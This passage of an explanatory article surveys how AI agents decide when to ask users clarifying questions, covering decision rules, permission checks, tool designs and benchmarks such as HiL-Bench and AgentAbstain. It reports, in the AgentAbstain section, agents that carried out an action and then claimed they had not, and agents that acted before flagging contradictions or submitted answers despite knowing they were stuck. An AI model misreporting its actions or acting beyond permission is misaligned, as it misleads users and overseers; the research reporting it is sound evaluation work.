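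In a separate test, Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions the agent could ask. The success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that extra questions add distracting material to the agent's context. An assistant can therefore ask too many questions even when the user is willing to answer them all.

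Information gain doesn't measure how much a wrong guess matters. If the assistant can't tell which of two names the user would prefer for a folder, asking gains one bit. Asking whether to delete the shop emails gains only 0.72 bits, because the assistant is already 80% sure, but a wrong deletion wastes two hours and a wrong folder name wastes seconds. Information gain is therefore a good way to choose between questions about the same decision, but a poor way to decide whether to ask at all.

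The last method separates doubt about the request from doubt about the action. An agent may be unsure because "find me a shirt" leaves out the size, or because it has a precise description but hundreds of similar shirts to search. Only the first problem calls for a question, but a single confidence score doesn't distinguish between them. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent rate both kinds of doubt at every step. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one correct reading) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details are missing). At 0.5 or above, it has to ask. It then rates its confidence in the action.

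This raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for asking at the right times from 0.39 to 0.68 across five models on household tasks in which half the requests were incomplete. It worked much less well on shopping tasks, where GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests.

Like any single cut-off, the fixed threshold of 0.5 has a weakness: it treats an unstated colour the same as an unstated bank account. A team could keep the separate rating but set the highest rating it allows according to how much loss a wrong assumption could cause.

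### Giving the job to a separate component

The extra ratings also made the agents slightly worse at their tasks. Averaged over all models and tests, success fell from 28.6% with one confidence score to 27.0% with Matsnev's method. In some failures, the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and very little on what to do.

An assistant can have one component look for missing information while another does the task. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested this design on programming tasks with details removed from the instructions. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two-part system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It performed nearly as well as agents given the full instructions, and it asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones.

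The gain of about eight percentage points is large for a change that doesn't alter the underlying model. It doesn't measure the quality of the questions, since a system can solve more tasks and still skip necessary questions. *CONTRA* lists this system among those that often do. In an inbox assistant, the component could read the request, the stored preferences and the planned actions, and return a list of gaps. Ordinary software could then apply the decision rule to each gap.

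### Where the rule is hard to apply

Models tend to be overconfident. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate in every test, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the test and method. Those figures concern confidence in completing a task, but an inflated estimate of *p* would do similar harm. Suppose the model estimates *p* at 99% for the shop emails. That is above the 98.75% needed for deletion, so the assistant deletes them, with an estimated expected loss of 1.2 minutes. If such estimates are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is actually 24 minutes.

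A team can correct for a model's inaccurate confidence scores by logging its guesses along with what users later say about them. If guesses marked 99% turn out right 80% of the time, the software should treat that 99% as 80%. Users don't report every mistake, so the log will overstate the model's accuracy unless the team also asks users about a small random sample of guesses.

The losses are usually unknown as well; nobody has measured, for example, how many minutes a user loses when an assistant deletes the wrong email. But the rule often works with rough figures. If the assistant is 80% confident and asking takes 1.5 minutes, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would lose the user more than 7.5 minutes. A team only needs to know whether a mistake would exceed that threshold, and sorting actions into "undo with a click", "an hour's work" and "can't undo" will usually be enough.

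Average harm can be a misleading measure when most mistakes are harmless and a few are terrible. Most wrongly deleted emails would never be missed, but one might have been evidence in a court case. Mistakes may also hurt people other than the user. In OpenAI's example, a text meant for the user's spouse goes to an ex, which might upset all three of them.

Long tasks involve many small uncertainties. Suppose an agent planning a trip makes 20 choices, each with a 95% chance of being right and a loss of 20 minutes if wrong. The expected loss from each choice is 1 minute, less than the 1.5 minutes a question takes, so an agent that judges each choice separately never asks. But the total expected loss is 20 minutes, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 64%. Asking 20 separate questions would take 30 minutes. If the agent instead lists all 20 assumptions and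 the user checks them in 4 minutes, the expected total falls to 9 minutes, including the checking, even if the user catches only three quarters of the mistakes.

The agent should show the list before it builds on its assumptions. A wrong date at the first step spoils the flight, the hotel and the airport transfer, so asking about the date early can prevent all three errors, while asking after the bookings helps very little. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that theories of when to ask all predict that timing matters in this way. It also cites research in which how well people did their own work depended on when they were interrupted, so *c* also changes during the day.

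The user may also be unable to answer because she is asleep or on a plane. *c* then includes any loss caused by waiting, which could be nothing when the agent is tidying an inbox, or a seat when it is rebooking a cancelled flight. The agent can send its question and work on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, such as archiving newsletters while it leaves the unanswered messages alone. LookOut's questions timed out, and the system waited longer before withdrawing when the user was more likely to want help. If a question times out, the agent should take the safest step the user has already permitted, or leave the matter alone and tell her.

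### Doubt about permission

The decision rule applies only to actions the user has permitted, because *p* measures only what she wants, not what she has permitted. In the original inbox request, she hadn't permitted deleting. Suppose the assistant is 99.9% sure that she would want the shop emails deleted. The expected loss from deleting them is 0.001 × 120 minutes, or about seven seconds, so under the rule, the assistant would delete them without asking.

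The software should check permission first and use the rule only to choose among the actions that pass. Adding a large penalty to *L* for any action without permission is not enough, because the expected loss can still be small if the model is confident enough. With a penalty of 10,000 minutes and a reported confidence of 99.99%, the expected loss is 1 minute, which is still less than the loss from asking a question. Overconfident models will report such confidence in the cases where a limit matters most.

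OpenAI separates actions that a request logically requires from those it doesn't clearly imply. The assistant should tell the user what it will do when an action is required, but needn't wait for approval. It should ask before doing anything the request doesn't clearly imply. If the action is sensitive or irreversible, it should also tell the user what information it would send, who would receive it, and whether anything about the recipient looks suspicious.

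The wording of a permission can be ambiguous. If the user once wrote "you can get rid of the junk", she may have wanted it permanently deleted or only moved out of sight. The assistant should archive the junk for now and ask what she meant. It can save her answer as a standing rule, which makes the answer more useful than one about a single group of emails. If she cleans her inbox every week, a question that takes 1.5 minutes today resolves the ambiguity for the next 50 cleanups.

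## Writing the question and training models to ask it

An assistant can ask at the right moment and still learn nothing if its question is too vague. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng describe a simulated user who wants a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. One model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. Another model asks, "Which period are you asking about?", learns that the user means 2019, and gives the right figure.

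### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose the inbox assistant asks, "Could you tell me more about how you'd like your inbox cleaned up?" The user has already described what she wants, so she will probably reply, "Just clear out the clutter." The assistant could instead ask:

> You have 23 emails from people you haven't answered. What should I do with them before your trip?
>
> 1. Leave them in the inbox
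> 2. Archive the ones older than a month
> 3. Archive all of them
> 4. Something else (type your answer)
>
> I'll leave them alone until you reply, and sort the newsletters in the meantime.
>
> ☐ Do the same before every trip

The new question asks only for the information that she alone can provide. It includes the number of emails, which the assistant looked up, because she may answer differently for 23 than for three. Each option corresponds to something the assistant would do, so it doesn't have to interpret her choice. The fourth option covers interpretations the other three miss. She can also see what happens if she ignores the question, and the checkbox lets her decide how long her answer applies.

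The list leaves out "Delete them" on purpose, because she hasn't permitted deleting and the assistant should ask for that permission separately.

Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer, but they steer the user towards the answers the model suggests. An open question works better when the answer is personal or hard to predict, for example when asking which memories to mention in a Valentine's card.

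### One interruption or several

Claude Code asks its questions through the AskUserQuestion tool. According to Anthropic, each call can contain one to four questions with two to four options each, and a question can let the user select more than one option. OpenClaw's *Ask user* describes a similar tool for one to three questions. That tool is meant only for decisions that belong to the user, not for routine confirmations or anything the agent could work out for itself.

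Asking several questions at once saves time because it interrupts the user only once. Suppose each question takes 30 seconds to answer, and the user needs another minute after each interruption to get back to other work. Asking four questions together then takes 3 minutes instead of 6. This works only if the questions are independent. If the answer to "Which trip do you mean?" determines whether the other questions matter, the assistant should ask it first.

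If an assistant asks its questions before starting work, the user is still paying attention. Claude Code asks questions especially often in plan mode, where it explores a project and proposes changes before making any. Research assistants have a similar reason to ask early, since one search can take many minutes. When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, ChatGPT typically asked follow-up questions before it began. Google's version, launched two months earlier, showed a research plan that the user could edit. A question directs the user to what the model is unsure about. A plan can also expose assumptions that the model didn't recognise as doubtful, but the user has to spot them herself.

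Some gaps appear only during the work. The inbox assistant can't ask about an invitation it hasn't read yet. It can set such messages aside and ask about them together at the end, unless the answer affects what it does next.

### When nobody answers

What happens to a clarifying question in Claude Code depends on the settings:

| Situation | What happens to the question |
|---|---|
| Ordinary interactive session | It stays open until the user answers |
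| The user has set a timeout of 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes | It closes after that time without input, and Claude continues on its own judgement |
| Auto mode | Claude is less likely to ask, unless the user's prompt or a saved set of instructions relies on it |
| "Don't ask" mode | Claude Code refuses the call, so the user never sees the question |
| The agent is a subagent | The question tool isn't available |

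"Don't ask" mode is for automated runs where nobody can reply. According to Anthropic, the question tool is unavailable in this mode even if a rule allows it. The agent has to guess or leave part of the work undone, so whoever starts the run should put the likely answers in the instructions. A subagent can report a gap to the agent that started it, which can ask the user.

For a time in 2026, Claude Code closed unanswered questions after a timeout by default and let the agent continue. Thariq, the member of the Claude Code team who made the tool, explained on the programmers' forum Hacker News that questions had been blocking long jobs. One user there described returning after hours to find that the agent had stopped early on to ask something. Others were unhappy that the agent had gone ahead without them. Thariq agreed that the change should have been optional, and Anthropic turned the timeout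 off by default.

He also wrote that he "did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", though some people used it as one. Permission prompts are safer for this because they never time out, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*.

When a question times out, Claude Code submits any options the user has already selected. If she has ticked two of the three folders she wants and then leaves the room, the agent may receive an incomplete answer. The software shows a countdown for the last 20 seconds, and any key restarts the timer, but this doesn't help a user who is away. A safer design would mark an answer submitted by timeout as unfinished.

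The opposite mistake is for an assistant to wait for an answer without making that obvious. *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, a bug report about the coding editor Cursor, describes a session that seemed to have frozen. According to the reply, the loading indicator stops when the agent is waiting for an answer. A label such as "Waiting for you" would have prevented the confusion, and a notification would reach a user who is doing something else.

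The product then has to store the answer. Claude Code returns the question's text and the chosen option to the model, which is enough for the current task. A lasting record should keep the question, because an answer like "Archive all of them" means little without it. It should also include the options the user saw, the date, and whether the answer applies once or every time. If the assistant proceeded because the user didn't reply, the software should record the assistant's choice as an assumption, not as the user's answer.

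### How people respond to clarifying questions

People will answer quite a few questions if the questions seem useful. In 2020 Jie Zou, Evangelos Kanoulas and Yiqun Liu tested a shopping system that found products by asking questions. Participants were willing to answer 11 to 21 on average, and 66% to 84% found the system helpful. Some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. The questions were short and the task was built around answering them, so a user who has given an assistant her inbox to save time will probably accept far fewer.

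The quality of clarifying questions matters more than their number. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), Zou and four colleagues gave people questions of varying quality while they searched for information. Good questions improved both their search results and their satisfaction. Poor and middling questions left people worse off than no questions would have.

### Why ordinary training favours a guess

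Companies train assistants partly on human preferences. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write similar replies. This puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage. Suppose 60% of people who send a certain request mean one thing and 40% mean another. A complete answer to the first reading looks useful, especially to a rater who reads the request that way. A question contains no answer, and its benefit comes a turn later, after the rater has finished.

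Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi proposed a remedy in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024). They simulated how the conversation would continue after each reply for users with different intentions, and judged the reply by the answers those users eventually received. In the example above, the guess satisfies 60% of users. A question followed by a suitable answer could satisfy nearly all of them, so the question is preferred. On factual questions, models trained this way matched their answers to the different intended meanings 5% better than models trained with standard preference labels.

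*CollabLLM* (2025), by Shirley Wu and colleagues, applied the idea to longer tasks such as writing a document. Its training simulates the next several turns of a conversation and rewards a reply according to how the conversation goes. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The training changed the model's whole way of working with people, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from asking questions.

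Rewards based on the outcome also give credit to every question in a conversation that ends well, even the useless ones.

### Rewarding the reply and the decision to ask

Li and colleagues address this with CIGAsk, a training method that adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer. The first measures how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

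The leave-one-out test for finding which memories shaped an answer uses the same subtraction. Here the software takes the log probability of the known correct answer with the user's reply and subtracts the log probability without it. If the reply to "Which period are you asking about?" raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.80, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the reply to a request for "more context" raises it only to 0.22, the gain is about 0.10. The software multiplies these gains by 0.3.

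A fixed copy of the model calculates the probabilities. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained instead, the scoring changed as the model learned, and performance fell sharply.

The second reward depends on whether people have labelled the request as ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for answering directly. With the invented probabilities above, the rewards add up like this:

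| Request | What the model does | Final answer | Gain from the reply | Decision to ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks about the period, answers correctly | 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.72 |
| Ambiguous | Asks for "more context", answers wrongly | 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | Answers correctly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Clear | Asks needlessly, answers correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |

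The training rescales the rewards before combining them, so the totals only show which behaviour the training favours. The model needs the labels only during training. Afterwards, it has to judge for itself whether a request is ambiguous.

Li and colleagues tested the method on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The scores below measure, from 0 to 1, how closely the final answers matched the correct ones. All results are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

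| Version of the model | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to decide for itself | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Also rewarded for correct answers | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Same, plus the reward for useful replies | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
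| Same, plus the reward for deciding when to ask | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk, with both added rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

In the second-to-last row, the reward for deciding when to ask replaces the one for useful replies. Prompting worked badly, as the model that could decide for itself whether to ask did so more often when the request was clear. Rewarding correct answers hardly taught it to ask, even though a question would often have led to a better answer. The reward for deciding when to ask produced most of the asking, and the reward for useful replies made the questions more useful.

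Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. If the test has the same proportion, then in every hundred requests the model asks a question on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones (the 26%), so most of its questions are unnecessary. The rewards may contribute to this, because choosing wrongly between asking and answering lowers the reward by 0.6 on an ambiguous request but only 0.3 on a clear one.

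A version built on another small model, Gemma-2-9B, did much better in this respect. It asked questions about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones, which is roughly 13 useful questions and three unnecessary ones per hundred requests. Its answer score was slightly lower, at 0.774. It would probably be the better model for an assistant that people use all day.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

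A reply can make the right answer more likely and still not be worth the question, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore estimate the value of a question by running the same task with and without it:

1. At some point in a practice task, the software lists up to six things the agent could ask about.
2. It usually runs the rest of the task five times with the same hidden user goal. In two runs, the agent carries on by itself. In the other three, it first receives an answer about one of two things from the list.
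3. For each of these two questions, the software subtracts the average result of carrying on from the average result after asking.
4. It trains a small predictor on these differences and trains the agent on the results of the same runs.

When the agent is in use, the predictor estimates the value of each possible question. The agent asks the best one if its value is above zero, and otherwise carries on. It can still ask questions of its own accord later.

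The software repeats the comparison throughout training because a question's value depends on the agent. As the agent improves, it may make better use of the answer or no longer need it. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the predictor during the agent's training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points across six tests.

They trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, and tested it on tasks including IN3, a set of vague and fully specified instructions. The trained agent asked a question on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Across the whole set, its accuracy in deciding when to ask rose from 65.74% before training to 83.95% after. This measure counts a question as correct when the instruction is vague and as a mistake when it isn't.

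An agent that asks every time would have an asking rate of 100%. It would also be 90% accurate on a set where nine out of ten instructions are vague, so accuracy alone can mislead too. Together, the two figures put an upper limit on how well the agent handled clear instructions. Overall accuracy is an average of the results on vague and clear instructions, weighted by how many there are of each. Since the overall accuracy of 83.95% is below the 85.6% asking rate on vague instructions, the agent must have handled the clear ones correctly less than 83.95% of the time. If half the set were vague, the figure would be about 82%, and if nine in ten were, about 69%.

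The agent could tell when to ask, but it often didn't find out everything it needed. On IN3, it recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. In another test with missing information, it resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of tasks. Huang and colleagues also adapted *CollabLLM*'s approach to the same model, and this version was 67.9% accurate at deciding when to ask. They trained it on a fixed set of simulated conversations, so we can't infer much about the original system from the comparison.

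CLEAT learns what to ask about but not how to phrase it. For missing information, its questions use the template "Could you tell me:" and then the missing item. A product could keep the predictor and replace the template with one that adds options and a default. It would also need to set a penalty for each question. Where a test doesn't specify one, CLEAT sets the penalty to zero and asks whenever the expected benefit is above zero.

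### Training with users who always answer

Both methods rely on user simulators, models that play the user. CIGAsk tells GPT-4o exactly what the user meant and instructs it to give only the detail the model being trained asks for and to push back if the question is vague. This teaches the model to ask precise questions, but real people are less predictable and sometimes volunteer what the assistant needs in reply to a poor question or ignore a good one. In Zou, Kanoulas and Liu's shopping study, 12% to 17% of answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for.

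When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter model as the user simulator, the results barely changed. With a 3-billion-parameter simulator, the answer score fell to 0.677, and the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. In a check of eight cases, this simulator's reply matched the user's intention only once. The trained model had probably learned, correctly, that asking this simulator rarely helped. A model trained with perfectly cooperative simulated users may instead learn that asking usually helps, and then ask real users too readily.

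The methods also need things that everyday use doesn't provide. CIGAsk requires a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training request, but a request such as tidying an inbox has no correct answer to check against. CLEAT has to replay the same conversation several times with the same user goal, which is impossible with a live user. Neither has been tested on models as large as those used by leading assistants.

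A team can make its simulated users less cooperative by having some of them skip questions, misunderstand them or change their minds. It can also learn from real use by logging each question, whether the user answered, and whether the answer changed what the assistant did. If nearly everyone chooses "Leave them in the inbox", the assistant can state that choice as an assumption instead of asking.

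## Measuring whether an assistant asks when it should

A log can show which of an assistant's questions users answered, but not which questions the assistant should have asked. If the inbox assistant guesses wrongly and the user never notices, the log looks the same as it would after a correct guess. Researchers avoid this problem by hiding a detail from the assistant, so they know what it is missing.

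### Building a test around a missing detail

These tests usually start from a task with a known solution, such as "Archive newsletters older than 30 days". A team can turn it into a test in five steps:

1. Remove or contradict a detail. "Archive my old newsletters" no longer says how old.
2. Run the assistant several times without letting it ask. If it usually gets the right result anyway, it didn't need the detail.
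3. Run it again with the detail restored. If it still fails, the task is too hard to show anything about asking.
4. Give the detail to a user simulator, which reveals it only if the assistant asks about it.
5. Keep the complete version in the test as well. If the assistant asks how old the newsletters should be when the request already says so, the question is needless.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, show why the second step matters. They removed details from office tasks and had agents try the 233 altered versions. Agents always failed on 146, had mixed results on 54, and reliably worked out the missing detail on 15. The other 18 had become different but valid tasks. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users, so an agent has no reason to ask.

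### Gaps that appear only during the work

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark): Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, April 2026) presents the most demanding of these tests. It has 150 programming tasks and 150 tasks in which an agent writes a database query. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. Of these, 42% are missing details, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one task, the agent must count "quick" pit stops with no definition of "quick". In another, the request is about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

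Most of the gaps aren't visible in the request. An agent asked to filter schools by overall rating, for example, finds out that there are seven similar rating columns only when it opens the database. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had only the task description and a tool for asking questions, and 63% when it could also explore the database. An assistant that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of these gaps.

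Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model solved it about 90% of the time when given all the missing information. They also rejected gaps that an agent could fill with a common default, such as retrying a failed connection three times. When an agent asks a question, another model compares it with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

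The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with full information and then when it had to ask for the missing details. Ask-F1 measures how well each model asked.

| Model (April 2026) | Database tasks solved | Ask-F1 | Programming tasks solved | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% → 5% | 18.8% | 72% → 3% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% → 17% | 28.7% | 64% → 2% | 37.9% |
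| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% → 34% | 52.7% | 88% → 7% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% → 38% | 62.0% | 69% → 12% | 28.2% |

These drops are steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. Claude resolved 62% of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, an agent facing four independent gaps would resolve all four in only about 15% of attempts. The share of gaps resolved is therefore a better guide to how often agents ask.

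A blog post about *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", where an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the figure in the paper comes from 20 failed runs in which Claude had no way to ask. When it could ask, the figure was 40%, again from 20 runs.

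Elfeki and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a reward based on the share of gaps it found. According to the blog post, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks. Training on one type of task also helped with the other. Each test used only 30 tasks, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

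### How Ask-F1 works

Ask-F1 combines precision, here the share of questions that target a real gap, with recall, here the share of gaps resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks five questions and resolves three gaps, while another asks 20 and resolves all four. The table below shows their scores if each gap takes one relevant question to resolve. The last two columns add the user's time, at 1.5 minutes per question, to the time lost to an unresolved gap.

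| | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Time lost if a missed gap wastes 10 minutes | Time lost if it wastes 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 questions, 3 gaps resolved | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 17.5 minutes | 67.5 minutes |
| 20 questions, 4 gaps resolved | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

The first agent has twice the Ask-F1, but it saves the user time only if a missed gap wastes less than 22.5 minutes. An agent can't get a good Ask-F1 by asking about everything, but the score, like information gain, doesn't account for how much a missed gap matters. It also doesn't predict which model solves the most tasks. Claude solved the most programming tasks in HiL-Bench but had the lowest Ask-F1 on them, because it asked 4.7 questions per task and only 28% were relevant.

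A team that uses Ask-F1 should change how it handles repeated and combined questions. Elfeki and colleagues' definition of precision still counts a repeated question about a real gap as relevant, so if the first agent repeated its useful questions five times, its precision would rise to 0.80 and its Ask-F1 to 0.77. Their question tool also answers at most one gap per question, so an agent that asks about four gaps in one message gets one answer, although a person could answer all four at once.

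Ask-F1 can't measure needless questions on complete tasks, because recall is undefined when there are no gaps. A team has to measure those separately.

### Detecting a gap, asking and using the answer

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested three skills separately: noticing that information is missing, getting it from the user, and using the answer. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of software problems, leaving out much of the detail.

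The detection test gave agents a mixture of complete and shortened reports. When the prompt said only that the agent could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56% of the shortened reports and 8% of the complete ones. When the prompt called questions critical to success, it asked about 82% and 3%. That prompt made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask questions about 36% of the complete reports. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every report under the stronger prompts, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of them.

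Vijayvargiya and colleagues then required the agents to ask questions. Given the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 did 89% as well as it had with complete reports, while Llama 3.1 did 54% as well. Claude asked roughly four questions per report and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they obtained similar amounts of information. Claude explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

*LHAW*, from February 2026, has 285 altered tasks and tests newer models. On 100 tasks that involve outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% when it couldn't ask and 78% when it could. It had solved all of the original tasks because Pu and colleagues selected ones that it and two other models could solve. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs, and its success rate stayed at 79%.

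Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when the user's time is scarce. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that she was very busy and it should interrupt her only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. Being able to ask raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user but only 16.7 with the busy one.

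*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures how quickly agents get the missing details in 2,250 ambiguous coding tasks. Its combined score gives full credit for a detail that the agent obtains in its first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. An agent that asks for three details at once scores 1.0, while one that asks for them one by one scores 0.71. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing details, after 1.5 turns on average. CodeLlama-70B took 1.6 turns but recovered only 39%. The average counts only the details an agent recovers, so an agent can appear fast while missing most of them.

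### Searching or assuming instead of asking

An agent that notices missing information may search for it instead of asking the user. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoBench in June to test this. It has 211 search tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 planted ambiguities. Each task is a chain of steps, so choosing the wrong film or company at one step misdirects the later searches.

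Tao and colleagues compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous steps. The table averages the results of nine models.

| What the agent did | Share of steps it got right |
|---|---|
| Guessed after little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched heavily, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

Eight of the nine models did worse when they searched heavily than when they guessed quickly. This doesn't prove that searching made the guesses worse, because agents may search more when a step is harder. But more searching won't help an agent learn which of two films the user has in mind, so it should ask once a search turns up several matches.

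The agents often didn't ask unless the prompt warned them that a request might be ambiguous. With that warning, the average score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9% across ten models. Accuracy on whole tasks rose much less, from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with the warning, at 53.1%. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

Deep research agents, which search for many minutes and then write a long report, ask even less. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports on three junior researchers who used one of these agents for two weeks. When an answer disappointed them, they reworded the question and tried again. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. They had most often left out the scope, such as a place or period, or a precise technical term.

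Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test sets. They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and continued, or gave no indication that anything was missing. They also scored the answers against the original questions. The table gives the range across the three test sets for questions with all these details removed.

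| Agent (October 2026) | Asked | Assumed openly | Unaware | Loss of answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% | 26–65% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% | 36–63% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% | 40–60% |

The answers still looked reliable because the citations supported the claims about as often as before. In one case, the mention of surgery was removed from a question about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. The agent then wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and the answer's score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

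Stating an assumption didn't prevent these losses. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing. The assumptions didn't necessarily cause the difference, because the agents may have noticed mainly the worst gaps. No user replied in this study, so nobody could correct a wrong assumption, and the study can't show how much asking would have helped.

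### Acting when it should stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents on paired versions of the same task. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other, which differs in a single respect, such as a missing detail or a failed tool. It gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25% on average.

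Of the 17 models tested on 263 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but they made different mistakes. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and held back in 65.4% of those where it shouldn't. Claude acted correctly in 76.5% and held back in 79.0%. The better choice for a product depends on whether unfinished work or wrong actions would harm its users more.

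An assistant should be more careful when its action would change something, but these models weren't. On average, they correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. The harm a mistake could do apparently had little effect on their decisions, which is a good reason to put the decision rule in the software around the model.

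Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, an agent carried out the action and then claimed it had not. A test that checks only the final message would count those runs as successes, so a team should also check the log of tool calls.

### Where the tests agree and differ

The tests consistently show that noticing that information is missing and asking a good question are separate skills. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task in DiscoBench, but about 95% of them were accurate. Several models in HiL-Bench also asked mostly relevant questions but too few of them, though the shortfall was less severe.

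Vague words seem to cause more trouble than missing ones. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a file's name with "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the reference made the missing information easier to notice. In *ClarEval*, GPT-4o solved 6.7% of tasks with a vague term, compared with about 10% of those with a missing goal or requirement, a small difference in the same direction.

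Models in DiscoBench often detected false facts more easily than other ambiguities, but conflicting evidence was the hardest category in AgentAbstain, with an average score of 28%. This is likely because a search for something false finds nothing, while two conflicting records both look usable. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists the approved version as 2025, and an agent that reads only the file has no reason to stop.

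Results also differ between tests on which models ask too much. GPT-5.2 asked more than any other model in *LHAW*, but the newer GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro asked the fewest questions in HiL-Bench. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that each model family fails in its own consistent way. The contrast with *LHAW* suggests that behaviour also depends on the model version and on where information is missing. *LHAW* removed details from the request itself, while the gaps in HiL-Bench mostly appear later.

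The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before September 2026, so current assistants may score higher. A team should run these tests on its own model before relying on the figures.

### What simulated users leave out

The tests differ in how they catch excessive caution and in what happens when an agent asks.

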